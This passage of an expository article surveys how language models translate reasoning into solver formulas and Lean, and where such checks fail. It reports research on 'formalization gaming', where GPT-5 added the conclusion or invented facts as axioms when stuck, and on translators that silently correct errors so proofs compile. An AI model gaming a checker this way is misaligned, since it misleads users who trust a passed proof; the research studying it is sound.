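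That advantage disappeared on FOLIO, a set of expert-written problems in more natural English. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the solver and 75.3% with written reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. One problem includes the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read the book *Walden*. The solver could not prove that Harry gained knowledge because the formulas did not include the premise that Harry is a person, which human readers supply without noticing. The printed formulas also omit that *Walden* is a book, although this is in the problem.

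LINC has the model translate each problem ten times and takes the most common verdict. This improves accuracy but complicates the guarantee, because a certificate can show that a verdict follows from one translation but not that the majority vote selected an accurate translation.

A user can inspect the formulas the language model writes and, if the solver outputs one, the proof. Logic-LM puts each formula beside its sentence, so a reader who knows the notation can compare them one by one. The proof shows which premises the solver used and how it got from the formulas to the verdict, but not why the model chose those formulas.

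### When the solver gives no answer

Ye and colleagues distinguish three ways the solver can fail to return an answer. Execution may fail because a formula is malformed or the solver runs out of time. The constraints may contradict each other, as x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 do. Or the constraints may allow several answers, as x = y + 1 and x > 0 do. In all three cases the system can decline to answer, whereas a model reasoning in prose may still state a conclusion confidently.

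Malformed formulas were common in 2023. Olausson and colleagues found syntax errors in 13% of GPT-4's translations, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 38% of those from StarCoder+, a smaller open model. The most common mistake was using a word such as "Summer" as a property in one formula and as an object in another.

The share of formulas that run also depends on the problems. Pan and colleagues report that GPT-4's formulas ran for 79.9% of FOLIO problems, but for only 32.6% of the analytical puzzles from the US law school admission test. Sending the solver's error messages back to the model raised these figures to 85.8% and 39.8%, but accuracy fell slightly among the formulas that ran. An error message can help the model repair a formula's grammar, but it contains no information about what the user meant.

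When the formulas didn't run, Logic-LM fell back on written reasoning. On the law school puzzles it got 43.0% right overall, against 35.1% for written reasoning alone. The solver answered about a third of the puzzles and got 60% of those right. This implies that the fallback was right about 35% of the time, no better than written reasoning alone. A system with a fallback should label which answers came from the solver, because users can't tell from the final answers alone, and about two-thirds of the answers here had no certificate.

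### When a prover's feedback repairs an explanation

A proof assistant can also help to improve an explanation for a conclusion that is already known. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, built a system that works in rounds:

1. A language model translates the explanation, the starting information and the conclusion into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. If Isabelle reports syntax errors, the model corrects them.
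2. The model drafts a formal proof, and Isabelle checks it.
3. If a step fails, the model receives that step and the sentences it relied on, rewrites the explanation and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

In one example, the premise is that a woman in a wicker chair is looking through a photo album, and the conclusion is that there is a lady with a book.

| Round | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
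| 0 | The lady is looking through a photo album, which is a kind of book. | Invalid |
| 1 | A woman can be called a lady. A photo album is a kind of book. | Invalid |
| 2 | The two sentences from round 1, plus: a woman who is perusing a photo album is with a book. | Valid |

The original explanation fails, though most people would accept it, because the premise uses the word "woman", not "lady", and because nothing connects perusing an album with being "with" a book. The final version states both links. Read in English, its last sentence also makes the sentence about photo albums being books unnecessary.

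With GPT-4, the share of valid explanations rose from 36% to 84% on everyday scenes, and from 12% to 55% and from 2% to 37% on two sets of science questions. Some of the original explanations failed because of syntax errors in the translation, so the low starting figures don't show that nearly all the explanations were bad.

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents an improved system. The system first has the model identify the subject, verb and object of each sentence. It also tries to prove "False" from the explanation, to catch explanations that contradict themselves. If it finds a proof of the intended conclusion, it keeps only the sentences that the proof used. With DeepSeek-V3, it ended with 95%, 90% and 73% valid explanations on the three sets. The 2024 method reached 69%, 38% and 31% with the same model,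 so most of the gain came from the change in method.

A model that may add premises can easily make an explanation valid, in principle just by adding a sentence stating that the conclusion follows from the starting information. Quan and colleagues had people check the 2024 results for this, and the reviewers found few explanations that merely repeated the question and few false sentences. On one set of science questions, just under 2% of GPT-4's repaired explanations contained a false sentence, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is wrong for snakes. In 2025, leaving out a check on words like "all" and "some" hardly changed the share of valid explanations, but people found more mistakes with those words.

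A user of such a system can compare the explanations from each round to see which missing premise the prover's feedback revealed. This is a practical way to make hidden premises explicit in ordinary English. But the conclusion was fixed from the start and the model revised the explanation until the prover accepted it, so the explanation can't be a record of how anyone reached the answer.

### When the model answers first

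In the third arrangement, the model reasons and answers in ordinary language, and a second system checks the reasoning afterwards. VeriCoT, which Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, introduced, keeps a growing list of established formulas and treats each sentence of the reasoning as follows:

1. A language model formalizes the sentence. If it fails after several attempts, VeriCoT marks the sentence *untranslatable*.
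2. A solver tests whether the new formula follows from the established ones. If it does, VeriCoT adds it to the list.
3. The solver also tests whether the established formulas imply the opposite. If they do, the sentence is a *contradiction*.
4. If neither is the case, the model looks for a premise in the source text or in common knowledge that would fill the gap. The premise must be consistent with the list, and the sentence must follow once the premise is added. Otherwise the sentence is *ungrounded*.

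A chain of reasoning passes only if every sentence in it passes. In Feng and colleagues' main example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. Under the source document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify.

| Sentence in the reasoning | How VeriCoT supports it |
|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The question supplies this as a premise. |
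| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | Common knowledge: a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | The rule in the document, which is more generous, implies this. |
| Charlie qualifies. | This follows from the earlier lines without a new premise. |

Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have found a contradiction if the second sentence had put Charlie's age at no more than 15. That can't be right, because the premise as they state it sets only an upper limit of 18. The solver would find the claim compatible with the premise but unsupported, so the correct label would be "ungrounded". A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the difference in years minus one. The sentence fails under either label, but the label affects the advice to the model. If a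 false claim is labelled "ungrounded", the model might look for a missing premise.

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The questions came from ProofWriter, BioASQ (biomedical research) and SARA (US tax law). The figures are percentages, and those for chains that failed can be calculated from the others.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers, chains that passed | Correct answers, chains that failed | Correct answers overall |
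|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 | 75.8 |
| Biomedical | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 | 81.4 |
| Tax law | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 | 80.0 |

Passing VeriCoT's check is a strong sign of a correct answer on ProofWriter but a weak one on the biomedical questions, where chains that failed reached the correct answer almost as often as chains that passed. Most chains that failed in biomedicine and tax law still ended in a correct answer. A failure therefore means that VeriCoT couldn't reconstruct the argument, and it isn't evidence that the answer is wrong.

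Feng and colleagues also sent the results back to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning. The share of ProofWriter chains that passed verification rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%.

When a chain fails, the fault may lie in the reasoning or in its translation. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell which by having a model translate the reasoning twice. One version stays close to the text, and the other first restates each step more strictly to expose hidden assumptions. If the two differ widely, or if the fault disappears after a harmless rewording, SymDiag attributes the fault to the translation. Repeated rounds of this auditing raised the share of cases that got through the pipeline from 53.4% to 81.4%, mainly by removing faulty code. The method can miss translation errors, because a model that misunderstands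 a sentence may do so in both versions.

For a faulty step, SymDiag can supply a *counterexample*, a situation in which the earlier statements are true and the step is false. If the step says that Charlie is at most 15, but the earlier statements allow an age of 17, then that age is a counterexample. This is more useful than a score because the reader can check it without trusting SymDiag. On 240 reasoning chains that people had audited, SymDiag made many mistakes but did better than a language model acting as judge, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 70.7 out of 100.

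Both systems show users which sentence failed and why. VeriCoT also lists the premises a reader must accept in order to accept the reasoning. Neither system shows that the reasoning produced the answer.

### Does the source support the premise?

VeriCoT depends heavily on the premises that the model finds. When Feng and colleagues switched off the step that finds them, only 3.3% of ProofWriter chains passed, along with 2.9% of biomedical chains and 0.6% of tax-law chains. The solver would accept even "the sky is purple" as a premise, so VeriCoT can use a language model to judge whether the document supports each premise attributed to it. The judge approved between 87% and 96% of these premises, depending on the subject. Common-knowledge premises have no source document, so the judge only decides whether they are acceptable.

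In CPUNeSy, the system that discards stored conclusions when someone erases a premise, Li and colleagues put the check before the deduction. The model proposes facts and rules, and a proposed premise has to meet several conditions:

- *Form.* It must be a properly formed fact or rule. In medical calculations, for example, the values need the right types and units.
- *Vocabulary.* It may not be a fact of a kind that the rules are supposed to derive. For Anne, the model could propose that she is a nurse, but not that she is tired.
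- *Support.* It must have backing in the source. For contracts, a language model rereads the text and judges whether it supports the facts that contributed to the answer.

The system also has the model read the source twice, and it answers only if both readings lead to the same result.

The restriction on vocabulary prevents a model that has already settled on an answer from writing that answer into the premises for the solver to derive. Li and colleagues prove that with the restriction in place, any such conclusion must come from applying a rule. However, the system would also have to ignore some good evidence. If Anne's name were on the night rota, the model couldn't enter "Anne works nights" as a fact, because that is the conclusion of R1. In the legal experiments, the restriction was only an instruction in the prompt. Li and colleagues later tested enforcing it on recorded proposals.

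Judging support is harder because it requires understanding the source. Li and colleagues measured the effect of rereading by keeping the model's two readings of each contract fixed and comparing the results with and without the rereading step. For DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers had passed the agreement test, and rereading held back 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. For another model, Seed, it held back only 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 correct ones. Whether rereading is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. It may have caught few of Seed's errors because a model that misreads a clause once tends to misread it again, a risk that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

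### Accuracy with recent models

Li and colleagues also compared solver-based systems with plain written reasoning on questions about contracts and on medical calculations. They reran Logic-LM and LINC with the newer models. The table gives percentages, and unanswered questions count as wrong except in the row for CPUNeSy's accuracy on the questions it answered.

| Method | Contracts, Seed | Contracts, DeepSeek | Medical, Seed | Medical, DeepSeek |
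|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 79.6 | 79.9 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Written answer with reference text | 73.2 | 74.7 | 76.2 | 85.5 |
| Logic-LM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.5 | 77.5 |
| LINC | 16.0 | 0.2 | 66.5 | 44.7 |
| CPUNeSy | 81.4 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 63.5 |
| Share of questions CPUNeSy answered | 93.0 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 66.6 |
| Accuracy when CPUNeSy answered | 87.6 | 88.7 | 92.9 | 95.2 |
| CPUNeSy with fallback | 84.9 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 90.4 |

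Bad reasoning alone wouldn't produce the zeros, since even guessing would get some answers right. Logic-LM most likely returned almost nothing usable on contracts. The original version would have fallen back on written reasoning in those cases, so the rerun seems to have left out this fallback, and the comparison puts the older system at a disadvantage. The result still shows that newer models haven't made translation reliable for every kind of text.

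CPUNeSy was more accurate than written reasoning on the questions it answered, but it left many unanswered. With DeepSeek, it left a third of the medical questions unanswered, often because the two readings of the patient's notes gave different values. If unanswered questions are counted as wrong, CPUNeSy is less accurate than written reasoning. Having the same model answer those questions without a certificate gave the best overall accuracy in all four columns.

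The solver helped most when answers required several steps. On 240 legal questions, the model K3 scored 84.6% with written reasoning and 98.8% with a solver. In many of the questions there was a missing link in the middle, as there would be if we removed R1 and then asked whether Anne's job made her tired. K3 tended to overlook the missing link when it reasoned in writing. With CPUNeSy's extra checks, the score was 97.1% because the system declined seven questions, but all 233 answers it gave were correct.

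On the same legal questions, CPUNeSy did less well with two other models, DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, scoring 7.9 points lower than the better of two methods without a solver. These models tended to make the same mistake in both readings of a case, so the readings agreed and the solver correctly derived the consequences of a wrong fact.

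## Whether the formal statement says what was asked

In the Xena Project post on AI-written Lean code, Kevin Buzzard gives two lines that look like a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first line names the statement. The second is, in essence:

`∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because compiling only checks that a statement is well formed.

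No checker can detect a mistranslated question on its own, because it receives only the premises, the statement to prove and the proof. If a translator turns two different English questions into the same formula, the checker receives the same input both times and must return the same verdict, even though that verdict may answer only one of the questions.

Buzzard's mistake would at least come to light when someone tried to prove the statement, because Lean would reject every attempt. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project that translates mathematical literature into Lean, lists statements that a bad translation has made unprovable as a type of error in their own right. Other mistakes leave a statement provable. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) reaches its maximum. All three of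 these versions compile:

| Formal version | Is it accurate? | Can it be proved? |
|---|---|---|
| If K is compact and not empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. | Yes | Yes |
| The same, without "not empty" | No, it fails when K is empty | No |
| If K is compact and not empty, then for every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x). | No, it holds for any function, since x can be y | Yes, trivially |

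The third version is the most dangerous, because it comes with a valid proof and has nothing to do with maxima.

Some inaccuracies do no harm. Let Γ* and φ* be accurate translations of the premises and the conclusion, and let Γ and φ be the ones the checker received. A proof of φ from Γ still answers the original question if

Γ* ⊨ Γ and φ ⊨ φ*

because φ* then follows from Γ* by way of Γ and φ. The formal premises may therefore claim less than the originals, and the formal conclusion may claim more. Trouble comes from mistakes in the other direction. "Nurses work nights" without exceptions is a premise that claims too much, and the third version above is a conclusion that claims too little.

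### Do models bend the translation to get a proof?

A model that both translates a problem and proves the answer could adjust the translation until the proof compiles. Kim and colleagues call this *formalization gaming*. Under their definition, it occurs whenever the translation contains an error and an accurate translation would not have produced a proof that compiles, regardless of what the model intended.

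In one experiment, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both released in 2025, received 303 logic problems in English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The model had to write the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation, or report that it could do neither. If the code didn't compile, the model received the error messages and could revise.

In the one-pass version, the model wrote the translation and the proof together, and between 87% and 99% of the results compiled. Kim and colleagues tried three sets of instructions:

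- The model could choose its answer freely.
- The model had to try to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another.
- The model had the same task, plus a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and saw no example of a model admitting failure.

If the premises are consistent, an accurate translation can't support proofs in both directions, so two successes reveal a bad translation.

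The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. When they could choose freely, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. After Kim and colleagues removed faulty FOLIO problems, no model produced proofs in both directions for more than four of the remaining problems under either set of instructions. The researchers found no systematic gaming in one pass.

The hint may still have had some effect. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed 124 cases in which a compiled proof led to a wrong answer, and attributed the error to the translation in 29. These were 17 of the 49 cases with the hint (35%) and 12 of the 75 without it (16%). In the other 95 cases, either the answer key was wrong, the problem was ambiguous or contradictory, or Claude overlooked an error, because a valid proof can't give a wrong answer if its premises and conclusion are translated accurately.

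### Two stages and 107 added axioms

Writing the formal statement and proving it in separate stages looks like a sensible safeguard. In the two-stage version, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. It then received this file and the English problem, with an instruction to supply the proof without changing anything else.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues set aside two cases from faulty problems and had Claude classify the rest:

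| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common-sense knowledge that the premises left out | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that created a contradiction | 12 |
| A mistranslation | 2 |
| Nothing inaccurate | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have done this mainly when it was stuck. Most of the problems involved had additions in only some runs, and those runs took more attempts on average than the runs without additions (2.06 against 1.31). The second stage also had no way to send a bad translation back, so the setup may have led to some of the additions. The 17 common-sense cases are less clearly wrong than the others, since people routinely supply such premises and the problem about Harry and *Walden* needed one.

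A simple program can find these additions, however serious they are, by comparing the two files. DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs. Its mistakes were in the first stage, where there is no earlier file to compare against.

Case 177 shows the difference. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last Summer Olympics. An explicit proof must link the two with a rule that whoever wins the most medals in the host city wins the most at the event.

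| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal premise | The US won the most medals in the place Tokyo. | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics. |
| Formal conclusion | The US won the most medals at the event "last Olympics". | The same formula as the premise |
| Proof | Adds the conclusion as an axiom | Repeats the premise |
| Answer | Uncertain | True, as in the answer key |

GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, couldn't prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom. It then identified the axiom as illegitimate, so it answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that its reading "would make the theorem trivial", but adopted that reading anyway. Its answer was right and its proof was valid, and Claude's review found no fault.

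DeepSeek-R1's reading of the premise moves the only real inference in the problem into the translation, so the proof doesn't show it. Many people would read the premise the same way, but Tokyo has hosted the Summer Olympics twice, so a careful reader might want to see that step and question it.

Claude also accepted a translation that turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its reviews by hand, they found six missed errors and some false alarms. Their finding of no systematic gaming therefore covers only what this kind of review can detect.

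### Translations that repair mistakes

VeriCoT and similar systems translate reasoning in order to find mistakes in it, so they need translations that keep the mistakes. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, test for this and name two ways to fail:

- *Error induction*: the original step is valid, but its formal version is false.
- *Silent correction*: the original step is invalid, but its formal version is true.

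They started with 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that experts had found free of errors, ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions. GPT-5.2 copied each step and introduced a small, plausible mistake. Three language models judged that 97.8% of these changes made the step wrong. Each system under test translated both versions into Lean. A separate AI prover then tried to prove each translation and its negation, so nobody had to write a correct translation for comparison.

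Let e be the share of original steps whose translation the prover refuted, s the share of corrupted steps whose translation it proved, and f the share of all translations that were not valid Lean. The lower bound on the share of inaccurate translations is

U = e/2 + s/2 + f

The formula halves e and s because each covers only half of the translations. Suppose a system translates 100 pairs. The prover refutes 4 of the originals and proves 30 of the corrupted steps, and 10 of the 200 translations are not valid Lean. Then U = 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.22, which matches the 44 failures in 200 translations.

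U is a lower bound because a real error goes uncounted if the prover fails to settle a statement. U also misses errors that leave a statement's truth or falsehood unchanged. Cornish and colleagues point out that U would be zero for a useless system that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1. The bound is an estimate because a few of the corrupted steps were still true, but excluding every corruption that the judges rejected changed no value by more than 0.01.

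Four of the eight systems were small models that developers had trained specifically for translation into Lean: Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun. The others were general models, namely Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus. Silent correction took several forms:

| System | Corrupted step | Lean version | Why it is provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | It corrects the sum. |
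| GPT-5.2 | A line segment is 12 units long (it is 13). | 12 = 12 | It drops the line segment. |
| Kimina | If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it is 45). | The same, with x a natural number | No natural number has 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise. |
| Qwen Plus | 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same, for natural numbers | Lean rounds such divisions down, so both sides are 0. |
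| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change = amount paid + total cost | The same, with the equation also as a premise | It assumes what it should prove. |

Kimina had correctly treated x as a real number when it translated the uncorrupted version.

All four specialised models silently corrected many mistakes. Goedel produced the fewest false translations of the original steps, and on the three harder sets of problems it also repaired the most corrupted steps. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training. An accurate translation of a correct step is always provable, so training only on correct mathematics doesn't teach a model to distinguish "translate this accurately" from "write something provable". The two goals conflict only when the input is wrong. Part of the pattern may arise simply because a weak model often produces invalid Lean, and a translation that doesn't compile can't repair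 anything.

U gives a misleading impression of Goedel, which ranks best among the specialised models because it rarely fails on correct steps. A user notices when a translation is invalid, but a silent correction produces a proof that seems to confirm the mistake. Anyone who uses such a system to check reasoning should therefore look at s separately.

The general models made far fewer silent corrections, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower U than Goedel on every set. Their prompt may explain some of this, because it included an instruction not to correct mathematical errors and an example of a false sum to translate as written.

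### Newer models and statements that are already wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) includes tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 15 of Astra's translations and 20 of Opus's, not counting those with defective source statements. Human reviewers confirmed a translation error in one of the 15 and three of the 20. These figures leave out errors that the judge missed, but they suggest that the best models now make few mistakes on mathematical statements of this kind, and that the judge's false alarms outnumber those mistakes.

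Four of the source statements were false as written. Opus made three of them true by adding missing conditions, such as that two spaces be nonempty, while Astra translated those three literally. The reviewers accepted both approaches. GPT-5.2 preferred the literal version of these three and the repaired version of the fourth.

An editor building a library of theorems would want the translation to add a missing condition and note the change, but a student who asks whether a step is right needs the step translated as written. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs in Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, about eleven times the rate.

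A common cause was the requirement that the code compile. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean can't express such a product, so the system kept revising its translation until the code compiled, which removed the student's mistake. This happened even though the prompt had told the model to preserve incorrect meanings.

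### When the statement takes thousands of lines

A mismatch can also occur without any mistranslation. According to the Xena Project, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Someone who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that Lean had verified the conjecture.

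An entire collection of formal statements can fail to match the original mathematics. According to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Meta announced in spring 2026 that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. For one of the books, Meta's paper gave a figure of 56% of the target statements. Members of the Lean community examined that book and concluded that none of its statements had an accurate formalization.

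Some accurate statements are simply very long. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. As Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) explains, every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group with a prime number of elements
- an alternating group on at least five symbols
- a member of one of sixteen further infinite families
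- one of 26 exceptions, the *sporadic groups*, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements

Axiom's AI agents proved this in 43.1 million lines of Lean. The theorem's statement fits on a few lines, but it names objects such as the Monster, the largest sporadic group, and each of these needs a definition. Buzzard reports that the file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and as of November 2026 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them.

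Checking 5,600 lines is far less work than checking 43.1 million, which is a benefit of computer-checked proof, but a specialist may have to check each of the 5,600 lines.

### Expert readers and automatic judges

The most direct remedy is for someone who understands both versions to compare them. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI translations of research papers, shows the source statements and the Lean versions side by side and warns that people still need to check that they match. Buzzard expects any mathematician who knows Lean to spot the mistake in a statement as short as the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

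People could also write the important statements themselves. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, using an axiom to skip every proof. In an online discussion (Carneiro and Commelin, 2024), Commelin wanted to bring this work to the current version of Lean and argued that people should write the statement by hand even if AI might one day write the proofs. A tool such as comparator can then confirm that an AI has proved that exact statement.

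Experts miss some errors. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theorem from a linear algebra textbook that applies to both real and complex vector spaces. An expert-curated collection stated it in Lean for complex numbers only, until another group of experts corrected it. The theorem doesn't mention which numbers it covers because the book settles that earlier. *Fyan* (2026) reports a similar error in a set of 300 test statements, where a Lean version was originally labelled acceptable even though it left out a condition, which made it false.

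Models can help check whether a formal statement says what was asked. Feng, Mao and colleagues had four experts spend about eight person-months marking which phrases of 460 statements matched which parts of the Lean code. They then tested eight models, of which GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding defects. Given the relevant background, Astra judged whether statements were accurate with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, the average of its scores on accurate and inaccurate statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the inaccurate statements, and in only 4.5% of those with at least two defects. One defect is enough to reject a statement, so missing the others matters more for repairing statements than for accepting or rejecting them. Fixing the defect that Astra reports may leave another in place.

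Astra did much worse when the background was missing. In 85 cases, the accuracy of the Lean version depended on text that Astra wasn't given, and it detected this in only 28.2% of them. In most of the others, it added an assumption of its own. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* includes a theorem that no AI translator can always determine when it should decline to translate, so larger models won't remove this problem completely.

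An automatic judge can also approve inaccurate translations. *FormalEvolve* (2026) reports that people manually audited 150 translations approved by an automatic judge and found 128 accurate. The audits also found severe mismatches among statements that already had a complete proof.

### Trusted libraries

A reader has less to check when a formal statement uses definitions from a trusted library. The Riemann hypothesis was an ideal case, because Mathlib already contained the whole statement. By contrast, Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, and there is no proof yet that might expose a mistake in it.

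A library can't prevent people from using its definitions wrongly. The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Mathlib's definitions, and they work as intended. The same is true of the rounded-down division that made Qwen Plus's wrong equation provable.

Outside mathematics there is often no library. In the problems Kim and colleagues used, the models had to invent their own vocabulary, as we did with "nurse" and "nights". Lean would not detect it if "nights" meant one thing in R1 and another in R2.

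### Translating back and comparing

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a check that needs no correct translation for comparison:

1. A language model translates a rule x into a formula y₁.
2. A model translates y₁ back into English, which gives x′.
3. A model translates x′ into a second formula, y₂.
4. A solver determines whether y₁ and y₂ are equivalent.

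If the formulas differ, a model picks the translation that appears wrong, and the system repairs it and tries again, up to three times.

They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first the two formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and subject. Repairs raised this to between 79% and 95%.

To test whether agreement meant accuracy, the study used a small language model to compare each original rule x with its back-translation x′. Across all the methods tested, the model classified the two as contradictory or unrelated for 16% of the rules that passed the solver's check and 29% of those that failed. The small model isn't reliable on legal text, so these figures are not error rates, but passing the check is still only a moderately good sign of accuracy.

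The method can miss a mistake in the first translation, from x to y₁. If x′ means the same as y₁, and y₂ means the same as x′, then y₁ and y₂ agree even if y₁ does not mean the same as x. A disagreement between y₁ and y₂ therefore indicates a fault in one of the two later translations, or an ambiguity in x′.

Take the hospital's rule that a nurse works nights unless the records show that the nurse is on leave:

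| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| x | A nurse works nights unless the records show that the nurse is on leave. |
| y₁ | nurse(x) → nights(x) |
| x′ | Nurses work nights. |
| y₂ | nurse(x) → nights(x) |

The solver can confirm that translations match perfectly even when they all omit an exception in the original rule. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Agreement between translations is probably still of some use in predicting whether they are correct, because the same rules tend to cause trouble in every translation. The rules that the system never repaired often had exceptions, nested conditions, or limits that depended on another quantity.

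Comparing x with x′ tests the first translation more directly, and nobody has to read formulas. A ward manager who saw the two sentences would notice that the second doesn't mention leave. But the back-translation has to be literal. If the model wrote "nurses normally work nights", the sentence would sound reasonable, and the manager wouldn't see that the formula allows no exceptions.

### Proving expected consequences

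People can test a formal statement the way programmers test software, by checking it against cases where they know the right result. They can prove things that should follow from the statement, and they can try to refute it. Setting x, y and z to 0 and n to 3 refutes the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trying to derive a contradiction from the premises would show that Kimina's x is impossible.

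A proof of the theorem is itself a test of this kind. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof of the classification by far the strongest evidence that the 5,600 lines define the right groups. If a mistaken definition had left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false, and Lean would have rejected every proof. But the proof can't rule out definitions that are too broad. If an entry meant for a single sporadic group also admitted other groups, the theorem would still be true and provable, but weaker than the real classification.

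Further theorems about each entry can address this. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight of the infinite families and 15 of the sporadic groups, and proves that each group is simple and how many elements it has. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, should have 7,920 elements, so a definition that gave a different number would be wrong. To apply these results to Axiom's theorem, someone would also have to show that both projects define the same groups.

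A wrong definition can still pass the tests that people think to run. Different simple groups can have the same number of elements, so checking that a group is simple and has the right size doesn't always show that it is the intended one. Höhn separates two families of such groups by counting their classes of *involutions*, which are elements that cancel out when applied twice. Höhn could add this test because group theorists already knew the two families were easy to confuse.

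## Whether the written explanation matches the checked proof

If experts agree that a formal statement is accurate and Lean has accepted a proof of it, there is very little reason to doubt the theorem. But most people will read the paper that comes with the Lean code, and the argument in that paper can still be wrong.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show how this can happen with a school-level example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, but the written proof they use is wrong. It factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that the product can't be negative because neither factor is. The factorization is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the product is −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

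A user gave this argument to GPT-6 Astra and asked for it as a Lean proof that compiles. Astra's proof used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor is negative, and Lean accepted it. If a teacher saw only the written proof and a note that Lean had verified it, the teacher would mark a wrong proof as right.

Here the formal statement is accurate and only the argument for it has changed, whereas in the silent corrections that Cornish and colleagues measured, the translation changed what a step claimed.

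The checked proof can differ from the written one even when the written argument is correct. The second example is about a symmetric matrix A, a square grid of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j equals the one in row j and column i. The theorem is that the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates so that every entry of A off the diagonal is zero, which turns the sum into a sum of squares. Astra's Lean proof skips this step and multiplies each entry of A by its mirror image across the diagonal. The two are equal, so adding up the products also gives a sum of squares.

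Both proofs are correct, but only the written one needs the theorem that suitable coordinates exist for every symmetric matrix. Someone who read the written proof to find out what the result depends on would get the wrong answer for the proof that Lean checked.

The task's setup explains both outcomes. The model receives an accurate formal statement and a written proof, and it revises its code until Lean accepts the code as a proof of the statement. The procedure doesn't compare the code with the written proof, which serves only as a hint. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

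### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

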